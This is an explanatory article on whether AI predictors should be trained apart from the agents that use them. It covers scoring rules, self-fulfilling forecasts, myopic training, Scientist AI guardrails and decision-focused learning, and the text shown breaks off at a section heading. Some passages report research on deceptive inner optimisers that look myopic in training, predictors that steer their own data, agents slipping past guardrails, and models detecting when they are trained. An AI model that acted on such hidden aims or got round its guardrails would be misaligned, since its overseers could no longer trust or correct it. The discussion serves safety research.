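# Separating prediction from agency: myopic training and predictors that influence their own data

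## Predictors, agents, and predictions that change what they predict

A predictor is a system, or part of one, that its designers train to output accurate statements or probabilities about what is or will be true. An agent is a system, or part of one, that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world. Many AI systems contain both. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about whether to train the two together or separately. Much of the disagreement arises because people read forecasts and act on them. A predictor's score can therefore rise because it predicts the world better, or because its predictions have made the world easier to predict.

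Forecasting bots are an example of predictors. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, runs tournaments for them. One question in its spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March. For its own entries, Metaculus gives a language model the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. It prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed and one scenario for each answer, then give a probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Metaculus scores this probability once the answer is known. The bot doesn't file papers or buy shares, whereas a program that trades shares to enlarge a fund is an agent because it picks each trade for the money it should make.

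An agent that contains a predictor is often a planner with a world model. The world model is the predictor, and it predicts what would probably follow from each action the planner could take. The planner then takes the action whose predicted outcome best fits its goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), which is about how to use predictive models safely, discusses a design of this kind. Its world model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and the planner picks the action that should lead to the most happy humans. The planner may well pick an action after which people only look happy on camera. In that case the predictor has made no mistake, because the cameras show what it predicted.

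People can consult a predictor in the same way. Forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow from a given action. Their accuracy is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025.

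### What the two parts can share

A predictor and an agent can share an objective, a training signal, parameters, or a channel to the outside world, and it helps to distinguish these kinds of sharing.

The objective is what the designers want a part to achieve. The training signal is the number used to adjust that part during training, and it can reward behavior the designers didn't intend. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a content recommendation system whose operators measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The operators want better predictions, but measured accuracy also rises if the recommendations drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and there are often billions of them. The predictor and agent may have separate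 networks or share one. The channel is the path by which outputs reach the world, such as a motor, a brokerage account, a web page, or a person who reads the output and acts on it.

A design can separate some of these and not others. A robot's planner and world model may have no parameters in common but still share a training signal, if the designers adjust both networks according to how well the robot does its job. In language models, the parameters often carry over while the training signal changes. Developers train a network to predict text, then adjust the same parameters by reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that people rate its answers highly.

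Proposals for "tool AI" try to limit the channel through which an AI affects the world. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against these proposals, describes them as having the AI only classify or predict while humans approve and execute every action. That rule doesn't restrict how the AI is trained. It also doesn't fully close the channel, since a forecast with a million readers can move a great deal of money even if the AI can't make trades.

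The dispute over predictors and agents is mostly about the training signal. Separation means designing and training the predictor apart from the agent that uses it. The agent acts on the predictions, but its success or failure is not used to train the predictor.

### Scoring a probability

The loss is a number that measures how bad an output was. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next examples, a very large number of times. When the outputs are probabilities, the loss can come from a scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability against the eventual outcome.

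The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A predictor that puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it stays dry. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the loss used to train current large language models is this score with the sign reversed.

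The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better. The same forecast of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on a wet day and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 on a dry one. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a predictor gives zero probability to something that then happens, its log score is minus infinity, whereas its Brier score is 1.

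The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the statement does not affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Announcing 70 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 90 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better. Under the log score, where higher is better, the expected scores are about −0.61 for announcing 70 per cent and −0.76 for announcing 90 per cent. More generally, let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the outcome has probability q, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as high as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if S(q, q) is higher whenever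 p differs from q.

The proviso in that definition is easy to miss. The calculation assumed a 70 per cent chance of rain whatever the forecaster announced. That assumption is safe enough for rain, but not for things people do after reading the forecast.

### A public forecast of a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, in which many depositors rush to withdraw their money at once. Depositors read the figure and decide whether to withdraw. Here p is the published probability, and f(p) is the probability of a run once p has been published.

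If nobody read the newspaper, the chance of a run would be the same for every p, so f would be flat. With readers, f probably rises, because most depositors stay home when the published figure is low and withdraw their money when it is high. But f could also fall over some range, because a high figure might prompt the central bank to lend to the troubled bank, which would make a run less likely.

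Either way, the forecast is a performative prediction, one that changes the chance of the outcome it predicts. A self-fulfilling prediction, or fixed point, is one that is accurate once people have reacted to it, which here means a figure p for which f(p) = p. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one such figure always exists, and there may be several. A low figure can calm depositors and so turn out right, while a high figure for the same bank can frighten them and also turn out right. Since both would be accurate, the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy alone, even though the choice matters a good deal to the depositors.

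The expected score is now S(p, f(p)), where p is the published forecast and f(p) is the resulting odds. Changing p changes both the odds and how well the forecast fits them, so the guarantee that came with proper scoring rules no longer applies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the forecast with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point.

AI forecasts have become good enough for people to act on. In the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the 0.26-point gap was not statistically significant. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers already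 use Mantic's AI when making trading decisions. He thought the effect on markets was probably real but small.

### Two routes of influence

A published forecast can affect the newspaper AI's scores by changing the outcome it predicts, as when an alarming forecast causes a bank run. It can also affect them by changing later questions and data. For example, Monday's alarming forecast might cause a fragile bank to fail, leading depositors across the country to move their savings to a few huge banks that rarely suffer runs. The AI's questions would then be easier from Tuesday on, so its average score would improve even though it had learned nothing.

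A predictor's data distribution is the probabilities with which it encounters different questions and outcomes, in training or in use. A predictor steers its data when its outputs change this distribution in a way that improves its own score. Much of the literature calls this "manipulation", which suggests intent, but the definition does not require it. Krueger and colleagues use a broader term, auto-induced distributional shift, for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, whether or not the change improves its score.

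They distinguish two forms of shift. The first changes who turns up, which for a predictor means a change in the questions. For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderates. The second changes how a given person responds, which for a predictor means a change in the answers. For example, exposure to a fake news story can make the story seem more accurate to the same reader afterwards.

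Some predictors have neither route open to them during training. A language model that learns from an archive of old text is doing postdiction, which means guessing something already settled but hidden from it, such as the next word of an existing page. Its guesses can't change the page or affect which page comes next. But if someone asks the same model to predict next month's bank failures and publishes the answer, that answer could affect which banks fail.

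### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training credits each output only with its own immediate score, never with its effects on later scores. Monday's alarming figure is credited only with Monday's score, even though the easy questions that follow raise the scores of later outputs. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over a stretch of time, so early actions get some credit for later rewards. Myopic training is attractive for a predictor because the training signal should give it no reason to sacrifice accuracy today for easier questions tomorrow. "Myopic" refers to looking ahead, not to memory, so the newspaper's AI may still draw on every bank failure in the record.

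Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner nonetheless behaves as if the incentive were not there. The newspaper AI's incentive to steer its data is present even under myopic training, because easier questions would still improve its long-run average. Myopic training can at best hide this incentive, and a change to the learning algorithm may reveal it again. With a fixed archive of old text, the incentive is absent.

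Myopic training does not by itself address a prediction's influence on its own outcome. If Monday's forecast causes the run it predicted, the gain appears in Monday's own score, which myopic training counts. A stop-gradient is a training rule that treats one route of influence as fixed, so training does not adjust the system to exploit it. In the bank example, training would treat the chance of a run as fixed when working out which way to move p, even though p helped set that chance. Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) applies the same idea to later data. Training adjusts a network's parameters only through their "legitimate" effect on the loss, which is the quality of the single prediction. It ignores their "illegitimate" effect, which is the influence of that answer on other questions.

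All of this concerns how training assigns credit, whereas myopic cognition is a property of the trained system. A system has myopic cognition if it does not consider the later effects of its outputs when producing them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes a predictor of this sort, which makes each output the best prediction it can and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier.

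Myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Training favours outputs that score well, and very different internal procedures can produce the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a capable language model might internally be a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its loss, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent seeking power. The agents on this list could be what alignment researchers call inner optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some aim, which may differ from the training objective. *Partial Agency* observes that an inner optimiser could give myopic answers on all the training data while having less myopic internal values. If its answers matched those of a predictor that really was myopic, the two systems would get the same scores, and nobody could use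 the training record to distinguish them.

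## The case for a separate predictor trained one answer at a time

Two essays that the alignment researcher Abram Demski published in 2019, *Partial Agency* and *The Credit Assignment Problem*, supply most of the case for a separate predictor. The full argument has six steps:

1. An agent needs accurate beliefs about the world, whatever its goal.
2. Feedback on a prediction shows how to correct it. Feedback on an action doesn't show what another action would have earned.
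3. Designers can therefore train a predictor alone, and many agents can use it.
4. If training rewarded the predictor for accuracy over time, the predictor would gain by making the world more predictable, and that aim would compete with the agent's.
5. Scoring each answer alone withholds that reward.
6. The predictor gives up some accuracy this way, but the agent loses little, because it can still explore and plan.

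In ordinary decision theory, an agent weighs each possible outcome by its probability as well as its value, so inaccurate probabilities lead to bad choices under almost any set of values. A wrong forecast of next winter's flu, for example, hurts both a hospital that wants shorter queues and an insurer that wants smaller payouts.

### Why predictions are easier to correct than actions

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* he claims that predictive learning gets its gradients "for free". Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60 per cent chance and it rains. The Brier score is 0.16. Knowing that it rained, we can also calculate what any other forecast would have scored, such as 0.04 for 80 per cent and 0.81 for 10 per cent. One observation is therefore enough to work out how much better a higher forecast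 would have been.

The result of an action doesn't show how other actions would have turned out. Demski imagines a company that earns 100,000 in a quarter and is deciding whether to reward or punish its chief executive. The profit doesn't show which of the executive's decisions produced it, and nobody observes what the company would have earned under different ones.

Reinforcement learning can work without that information, but it needs more trials. A policy-gradient method makes a program more likely to repeat its recent actions, in proportion to the reward that followed them. Suppose the program picks between two actions with equal probability, and one always gives a reward of 10 while the other always gives 12. Both rewards are positive, so every trial makes the program more likely to repeat what it just did, even when it picked the worse action. In the simplest version of the rule, a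 trial of the worse action moves the program's preference 5 units towards that action, and a trial of the better one moves it 6 units the other way. The average change is half a unit towards the better action. The program therefore learns only by averaging over many trials of the same situation, and Demski doubts that an agent in the real world will meet the same situation often enough.

Many reinforcement learning systems get around this by also learning to predict. In actor-critic learning, an actor picks the actions and a critic estimates the total reward still to come. If the critic in a chess program estimates the chance of winning at 50 per cent before a move and 65 per cent after it, the system can credit the move with the 15-point rise long before the game ends. The critic learns like any predictor, by comparing its estimates with what happens later. Engineers call the method "model-free"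 because nothing in it predicts the opponent's moves, but Demski points out that it still contains a predictor of expected reward.

His general claim is that learning to act involves learning to predict how well things will go, then using those predictions to improve the actions. He calls this part of the essay intuitive and conjectural, and gives evolution as an exception. Evolution improves behaviour directly, because each genome's reproductive success is already the feedback. But an animal can't use that feedback to learn within its own lifetime. Engineers can't simply copy evolution either, since they would have to decide which programs should reproduce.

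The predictor gets this gradient without trying other forecasts only if its forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The wet day shows what a 10 per cent forecast would have scored because it would have rained anyway. But if a newspaper publishes a high probability of a bank run and the run happens, nobody knows whether a lower figure would have prevented it. The predictor then can't tell how other forecasts would have scored, just as the agent can't tell how other actions would have scored.

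### A protected layer for beliefs

If designers can score predictions against what happens, without reference to any goal, they can train a predictor before deciding what an agent should want. A hospital and an insurer can use the same flu forecast for different purposes, and a designer who gives a planner a new goal can keep the planner's old world model.

Training the predictor separately also keeps the agent's goals from biasing its predictions. If the chess program's critic were rewarded for high estimates as well as accurate ones, the easiest way to increase its reward would be to rate every position as winning. The actor would then be rewarded even for blunders.

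Demski calls the resulting design a stratified system. An "incorruptible" epistemic layer, which handles beliefs, learns only from predictive feedback. It then supplies gradients to an instrumental layer, which acts. Demski arrives at this design reluctantly and calls it dissatisfying and impractical.

Demski objects partly because a single account of learning would be more elegant. He also sees a practical problem, since no predictor can predict everything. An agent crossing a road needs a good forecast of the traffic but not of the clouds, so the agent's needs have to influence what the predictor concentrates on. That influence may corrupt the predictor's beliefs. Demski's example is the learning classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, in which small procedures paid one another for useful work. A procedure that produced a good output received money and passed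 some back to the procedures that had activated it. Parasitic procedures soon accumulated money by activating useful ones without contributing anything, and researchers found this hard to fix.

Designers can partly address this difficulty by letting the agent choose the questions without letting its success affect how the predictor's answers are scored. The road-crossing agent would ask only about traffic, but the predictor would get no extra credit for an answer that happened to suit the agent. The agent would still influence what the predictor learns about.

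Demski also worries that a capable agent might not keep this arrangement. One layer pursues value and the other pursues accuracy, which looks to him like two agents where there should be one. If the acting layer broke down the barrier between them to get more value, it might destroy what had let it learn to act.

### Fitting beliefs to the world

Even without interference from the agent, a predictor could have an incentive to interfere with the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. If the newspaper's AI could predict more accurately once savers had moved to a few huge banks, a government that wanted many competing banks would be relying on a predictor that scored better when the government's policy failed.

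In *Partial Agency*, Demski describes the remedy in terms of a map and a territory. A loss function measures the mismatch between the two, and a system can reduce the mismatch by changing either one. People who want the truth change only the map. Demski calls a system a full agent if it uses every available route to its objective, and a partial agent if it uses only some of them. An AI that leaves its off button alone, even when staying switched on would help with its task, is a partial agent. So is a person who changes the world to suit their preferences but not their preferences to suit the world.

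Scoring each answer alone is a way to get a partial agent that fits its predictions to the world without steering the world to fit its predictions. The predictor gives up accuracy it could have gained by altering later questions, and Demski says "this is exactly what we want". This scoring doesn't guarantee the result, because training could by chance produce a network that steers even without being rewarded for it.

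Demski had previously expected attempts to build partial agents to fail. A full agent can exploit routes that a partial one ignores, so he assumed that any selection process would eventually favour full agents. In the essay he tentatively reverses this view. Learning requires repeating much the same task with feedback each time, and the feedback on one attempt mostly credits effects within that attempt rather than those that spill over into others. He therefore suspects that selection produces partial agents by default, and he writes that he knows of no learning setup that encourages full agency. If he is right, designers can get a myopic predictor from an ordinary training method, without starting from a system that has an incentive to steer and balancing its incentives until it is indifferent.

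Myopia rules out less than the essay first suggested. In the comments, a reader objected that a system scored one answer at a time could still tamper with the recorded answer to the current question. Demski agreed that myopia may be a weaker condition than fitting the map to the territory.

### What the agent keeps

An agent without a separate predictor also needs accurate beliefs and could gain from a more predictable world. Separating prediction from action becomes important when designers want to withhold the long-run reward from predictions but keep it for actions.

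Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training is myopic. In an undivided agent, setting γ to 0 makes both its predictions and its actions short-sighted. A divided system can use γ = 0 for the predictor and 0.99 for the agent.

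Demski illustrates what a short-sighted agent loses with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. Over many rounds, a driver with a firm reputation for going straight scores 1 a round, because the opponent does best to swerve. Training that credits each move only with that round's score doesn't reward building the reputation. Two drivers trained this way can settle into each going straight a tenth of the time, and they then average −0.1 a round.

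A predictor that forgoes long-run gains won't make its later questions easier, and it won't give a poor answer today to draw out data that would improve its answers tomorrow. The agent can make up for both. A medical agent that can't tell which of two infections a patient has can order a blood test, because its training rewards it for the better treatment that follows. A farming agent can build a greenhouse if a more predictable crop is worth the cost. In each case, the agent decides whether to gather information or make the world more regular, and the agent is the part of the system whose goal the designers meant to be pursued in the world.

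For this to work, though, the agent has to know which of the predictor's uncertainties more information could reduce. A forecast of 50 per cent could describe a fair coin, where nothing more can be learned before the toss, or an infection that one cheap test would identify. An agent that can't tell these cases apart won't know which test to order. The claim that the agent loses little by separation is therefore stronger for a predictor that reports its rival explanations as well as its final probability.

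### The predictor as a gear in a larger agent

A predictor can be trained separately and still be part of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In such a design, the predictor is a world model trained only on prediction error. A second component, the value function, learns to rate predicted outcomes, and a planner uses both to choose actions. The world model can learn by postdiction and still become good at forecasting, because the regularities that explain past data often continue to hold.

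Separating the world model from the rest of the agent removes one possible source of unwanted aims, but most of the work of aligning the agent remains. Even if we could prove that the world model would never try to influence anything, the goals of the value function and the planner might still be badly wrong. Improving the world model could even make matters worse. If the planner picks actions after which people only look happy on camera, a better model would help it find more of them.

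### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped establish modern neural networks, has gone especially far in separating prediction from agency. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that on 3 June 2025 he announced LawZero, a nonprofit that would build an AI without the ability to act independently. He and his co-authors call the design Scientist AI.

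Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions open to it) to become a dangerous agent. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence without the goals, and its only action is to give probabilities. It has two components, a world model that proposes explanations and an inference machine that answers questions.

The world model generates theories about what causes what and gives each theory T a probability in the light of the data:

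P(T | data) ∝ P(T) × P(data | T)

The first factor is the prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The second factor is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true.

The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

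P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well. One implies that a new dose would harm 40 per cent of patients, and the other that it would harm none. An ordinary network can fit the results by settling on either theory, so it might report no risk. Scientist AI would average the two and report a risk of 20 per cent. It would also keep both theories on record, so its users could see that the figure reflects uncertainty about which theory is right, and that another experiment could reduce that uncertainty.

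There are too many theories to compute this average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues compare the task with the board game Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. The world model corresponds to the rules, and it can generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needs. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, but they admit that existing methods of this kind have handled only specialised theories, short enough for networks much smaller than today's leading models.

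Scientist AI scores each answer separately and also trains on a fixed dataset that its answers can't affect. Once trained, it handles each query with no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues rule out persistent memory because they think it could store goals and knowledge of the system's own situation.

A fixed dataset brings back the problem of exploration, because someone has to decide what data to collect next. The proposed method scores experiments by information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. For two equally probable theories, the gain is zero if they predict the same result and one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty. Another network would suggest experiments, favouring those with higher information gain, and people would carry them out.

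This network chooses actions for their expected results, which brings some agency back into the design. Its goal of gaining information is narrow, but it could still look for odd ways to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that it might favour experiments that tamper with the source of the data. They would exclude such experiments and have a second copy of Scientist AI screen the rest for danger.

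### Guarding other agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build powerful agents whatever the risks, so they propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent would submit an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it leads to harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch, and treats the predictor as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls.

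A single estimate can hide how ambiguous the evidence is. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities and having it judge the action by the upper end. The guardrail could then allow the action, refuse it or defer the decision. If the threshold were 5 per cent, the guardrail would not immediately allow an action with a risk between 1 and 8 per cent.

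Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because a cleverer agent might find a way past it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) bases an objection on this requirement. It presents theorems to show that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. But if the filter is as intelligent as the agent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

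The objection is strongest when someone is choosing what to build from scratch. But companies already sell agents, and many customers want software that carries out tasks, which a system that only returns probabilities can't do alone. A guardrail as capable as those agents would still be useful. The theorems are harder to dismiss, since they would apply whenever a new agent became more capable than its guardrail.

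Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Each answer could be an honest prediction while the whole loop pursued the goal. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails against this too, along with legal and regulatory measures.

### What LawZero has published

LawZero has revised the design since 2025. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* centers the design on a Predictor, which takes a statement, such as one about rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and returns the probability that it is true. The training data presents verified measurements as facts but records a contested claim only as something a certain person claimed, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

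The revised design also has a rule called consequence invariance, under which the training signal can't depend on what the Predictor's outputs cause. LawZero illustrates the need for it with a World Cup footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose and then throws the match. Throwing the match raises his score on that same prediction, so scoring each answer separately would not remove his incentive. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive as well as any incentive to influence scores on later questions.

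Ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the chance of harm both if the user sees that figure and if the user sees nothing. In LawZero's example, the estimated chance that releasing the figure causes harm is 30 per cent, which is far above any sensible limit for a toxin, so the Scaffold withholds the prediction. Any agency the system needs, such as searching or using tools, also belongs in code that people can inspect. The Predictor can predict whether an action would break a moral principle without having any preference about whether anyone breaks it, and LawZero does not claim that it has good values.

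In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. It proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

By late 2026, LawZero's research page also listed a non-technical overview and an experimental study of existing language models. In the study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models as the models read a passage, and the models could often identify which sentence was affected. This may matter for safety because a model that can detect such disturbances might also detect when it is being trained. The study didn't test Scientist AI, and none of these publications reports results from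 a trained Predictor. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that attaches to existing models, perhaps in partnership with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

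## The case for training prediction and action together

Some researchers would let an agent's successes and failures train its predictor too. One reason is that no predictor can get everything right, and a loss that measures only accuracy favours the questions that come up most often, even when the agent's important decisions depend on rare ones.

Suppose a traffic predictor is equally inaccurate at all hours, and a certain bridge closes for one hour in every thousand. Halving the error for that hour lowers the average error by 0.05 per cent. Cutting the error by 1 per cent in all the remaining hours lowers the average by almost 1 per cent, so training favours the second change, though an ambulance service might well prefer the first.

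### Training on the cost of a decision

Even on a single question, the more accurate forecast can lead to the worse decision. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads, which will take 30 and 34 minutes. Predictor A forecasts 33 and 32 minutes, so its squared error is 9 + 4 = 13. Predictor B forecasts 40 and 44 minutes, so its squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. A is far more accurate by this measure, but a driver who relies on it will take the slower road. A driver who relies on B will take the faster one, because B overestimates both times by ten minutes and so gets the difference between them right.

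Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that follow from its forecasts. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss for this purpose:

loss = (true cost of the option that looked best) − (true cost of the option that was best)

Predictor A's loss is 34 − 30 = 4 minutes, and B's is zero.

This loss is hard to use in training because it changes in jumps. If A lowers its forecast for the first road from 33 minutes to 32.1, the driver still takes the second road and the loss is still 4. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't show that the change was in the right direction. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive a substitute, SPO+, which has a usable slope. For these two roads it is max(0, 4 − 2g), where g is the forecast for the second road minus the forecast for the first. A's gap is −1, which gives a loss of 6, and each minute added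 to the gap lowers the loss by 2. B's gap is 4, so its loss is zero.

They illustrate the difference with 20 data points and two roads whose travel costs follow curves. A linear predictor can't match these curves. The lines with the smallest squared error run close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so over a certain range they lead to the wrong choice of road. The lines trained on decisions look nothing like the data, but they lead to the right choice for all 20 points.

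Elmachtoub and Grigas then simulated routes through a five-by-five grid with 40 roads. They trained linear predictors on between 100 and 5,000 examples and made the relationship between the inputs and the true costs increasingly curved. When the relationship was straight or only slightly curved, ordinary least squares did as well as SPO+, and with noisy data it did slightly better. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally did better than least squares. With 5,000 examples, though, a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves, did about as well as SPO+ without any information about the routes. Results were similar for simulated portfolios of 50 assets.

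A theorem in the same paper explains why joint training helps in some cases and not others. If there is a single best option, a predictor that correctly predicts the average costs also achieves the lowest possible expected decision loss, so training an accurate enough predictor on decisions would not reduce that loss further. The argument for joint training depends on the predictor being too simple or having too little data, and it should weaken on any given task as predictors improve. It probably never disappears for a predictor of the whole world, which will always be too simple for some of the questions an agent might ask.

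A predictor trained on one decision may be useless for any other, whereas a hospital and an insurer can share an accurate flu forecast. A driver who had to arrive within 35 minutes and relied on B's forecast would stay at home, although the first road takes only 30. The decision loss also ignores the scale of the forecasts, so 3 and 3.4 minutes would score as well as the true times. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing the decision loss with squared error to avoid the strangest forecasts. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses SPO+ because the decision loss is hard to minimise directly.

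### Accurate world models that plan badly

Robotics researchers have the same problem when they train a world model for a planner. In the usual method, model-based reinforcement learning, they fit the model to recorded movements by the log score, and the planner then chooses the actions with the best predicted reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call the problem "objective mismatch" because these two objectives differ.

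Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's log score with the reward a planner earned by using it. On data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with more accurate models. On data covering the full range of positions and speeds, accuracy and reward had no clear relationship.

In another experiment, they searched for changes to a good cart model that would reduce the planner's reward without reducing the model's accuracy, as measured by the log score. They changed only the last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log score slightly improved. This is a reason to be cautious about using the log score to choose a world model. But they were looking for a bad model, so we can't infer from this how often ordinary training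 would produce one.

They proposed a milder remedy than training on reward, which was to give more weight to predictions close to an expert controller's path and less to predictions about positions the cart should never reach. The planner did better when data was scarce, although its results became more variable with larger datasets. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is often what the agent is trying to find.

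This remedy works quite well with a separate predictor. The weights depend on the situation, not on the forecast, so the true probability is still the best answer to every question. The weights affect only which questions a limited predictor makes its errors on, much as an agent's choice of questions does. The decision loss for the two roads, by contrast, gives a false pair of forecasts the same score as the true pair.

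*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the world model and the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, on one objective, a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect. A third network learns to distinguish real movements from predicted ones. The model learns to make predictions that this network can't tell from real movements, and the policy learns to avoid situations where it can. The method was competitive with earlier ones and did better on some tasks that need a lot of exploration, but it gives up the separation between prediction and action.

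Researchers haven't settled how to train a world model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey several families of solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and treat the question as open. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the objectives of the model and the policy are neither fully aligned nor fully separable. A model that overfits to the agent's current behavior is often acceptable if the agent has one fixed task, but it can fail when the environment changes, so fitting the predictor closely to current decisions may make it less useful for later ones.

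### When separate design loses nothing

In control theory, the separation principle lets engineers design the predictor and the agent separately without losing performance. It applies to systems with linear dynamics that the engineers know in advance, a quadratic objective and Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve).

Consider a ship that should stay on a straight course. Let x be its distance from the course, u the rudder setting and y a noisy reading of its position:

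xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + noise

yₜ = xₜ + noise

The penalty at each step is x² + r u², where r sets the weight on rudder use. An engineer first builds an estimator, the Kalman filter, which combines the readings into a best estimate x̂ with error variance P. Separately, the engineer works out the best steering rule for a ship whose position is known exactly, which is u = −Kx, where K is a fixed or scheduled number. Replacing x with x̂ in this rule gives the best steering for the real ship.

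The two designs fit together because the expected squared distance from the course splits into two terms:

E[x²] = x̂² + P

The quadratic cost allows this split. The dynamics are linear, so turning the rudder moves the ship and the estimate by the same known amount and doesn't change the error between them. With Gaussian noise, x̂ and P summarise everything the readings reveal about the position. Steering can therefore reduce only the first term, and the best way to do that is to steer as if the estimate were exact.

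The principle fails when actions also affect what the controller learns. Suppose the engineer doesn't know b, the strength of the rudder. Holding the rudder straight reveals nothing about b, because b × 0 is zero whatever b is, while a hard turn reveals a lot. The engineer may therefore do better by turning harder than would be best if the current estimate were exact, in order to steer better later. Control theorists call this dual control. A controller that treats its best estimate as the truth will never turn harder in order to learn about b.

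This doesn't show that the ship's steering results should train its estimator. A separate estimator could report a full set of probabilities for b and how each possible turn would change them. In principle, the planner could then choose the best turn. For anything much more complicated than a ship's rudder, though, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so engineers have to approximate and decide which errors to tolerate, as they do with the two roads.

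According to Lambert and colleagues, engineers who fit a model first and use it for any task afterwards assume that the data cover every situation, that the data are almost unlimited, and that the model holds everywhere. Reinforcement learning rarely meets these conditions, because agents collect most of their data near the paths they already take.

### Ngo and Shah on who has to look ahead

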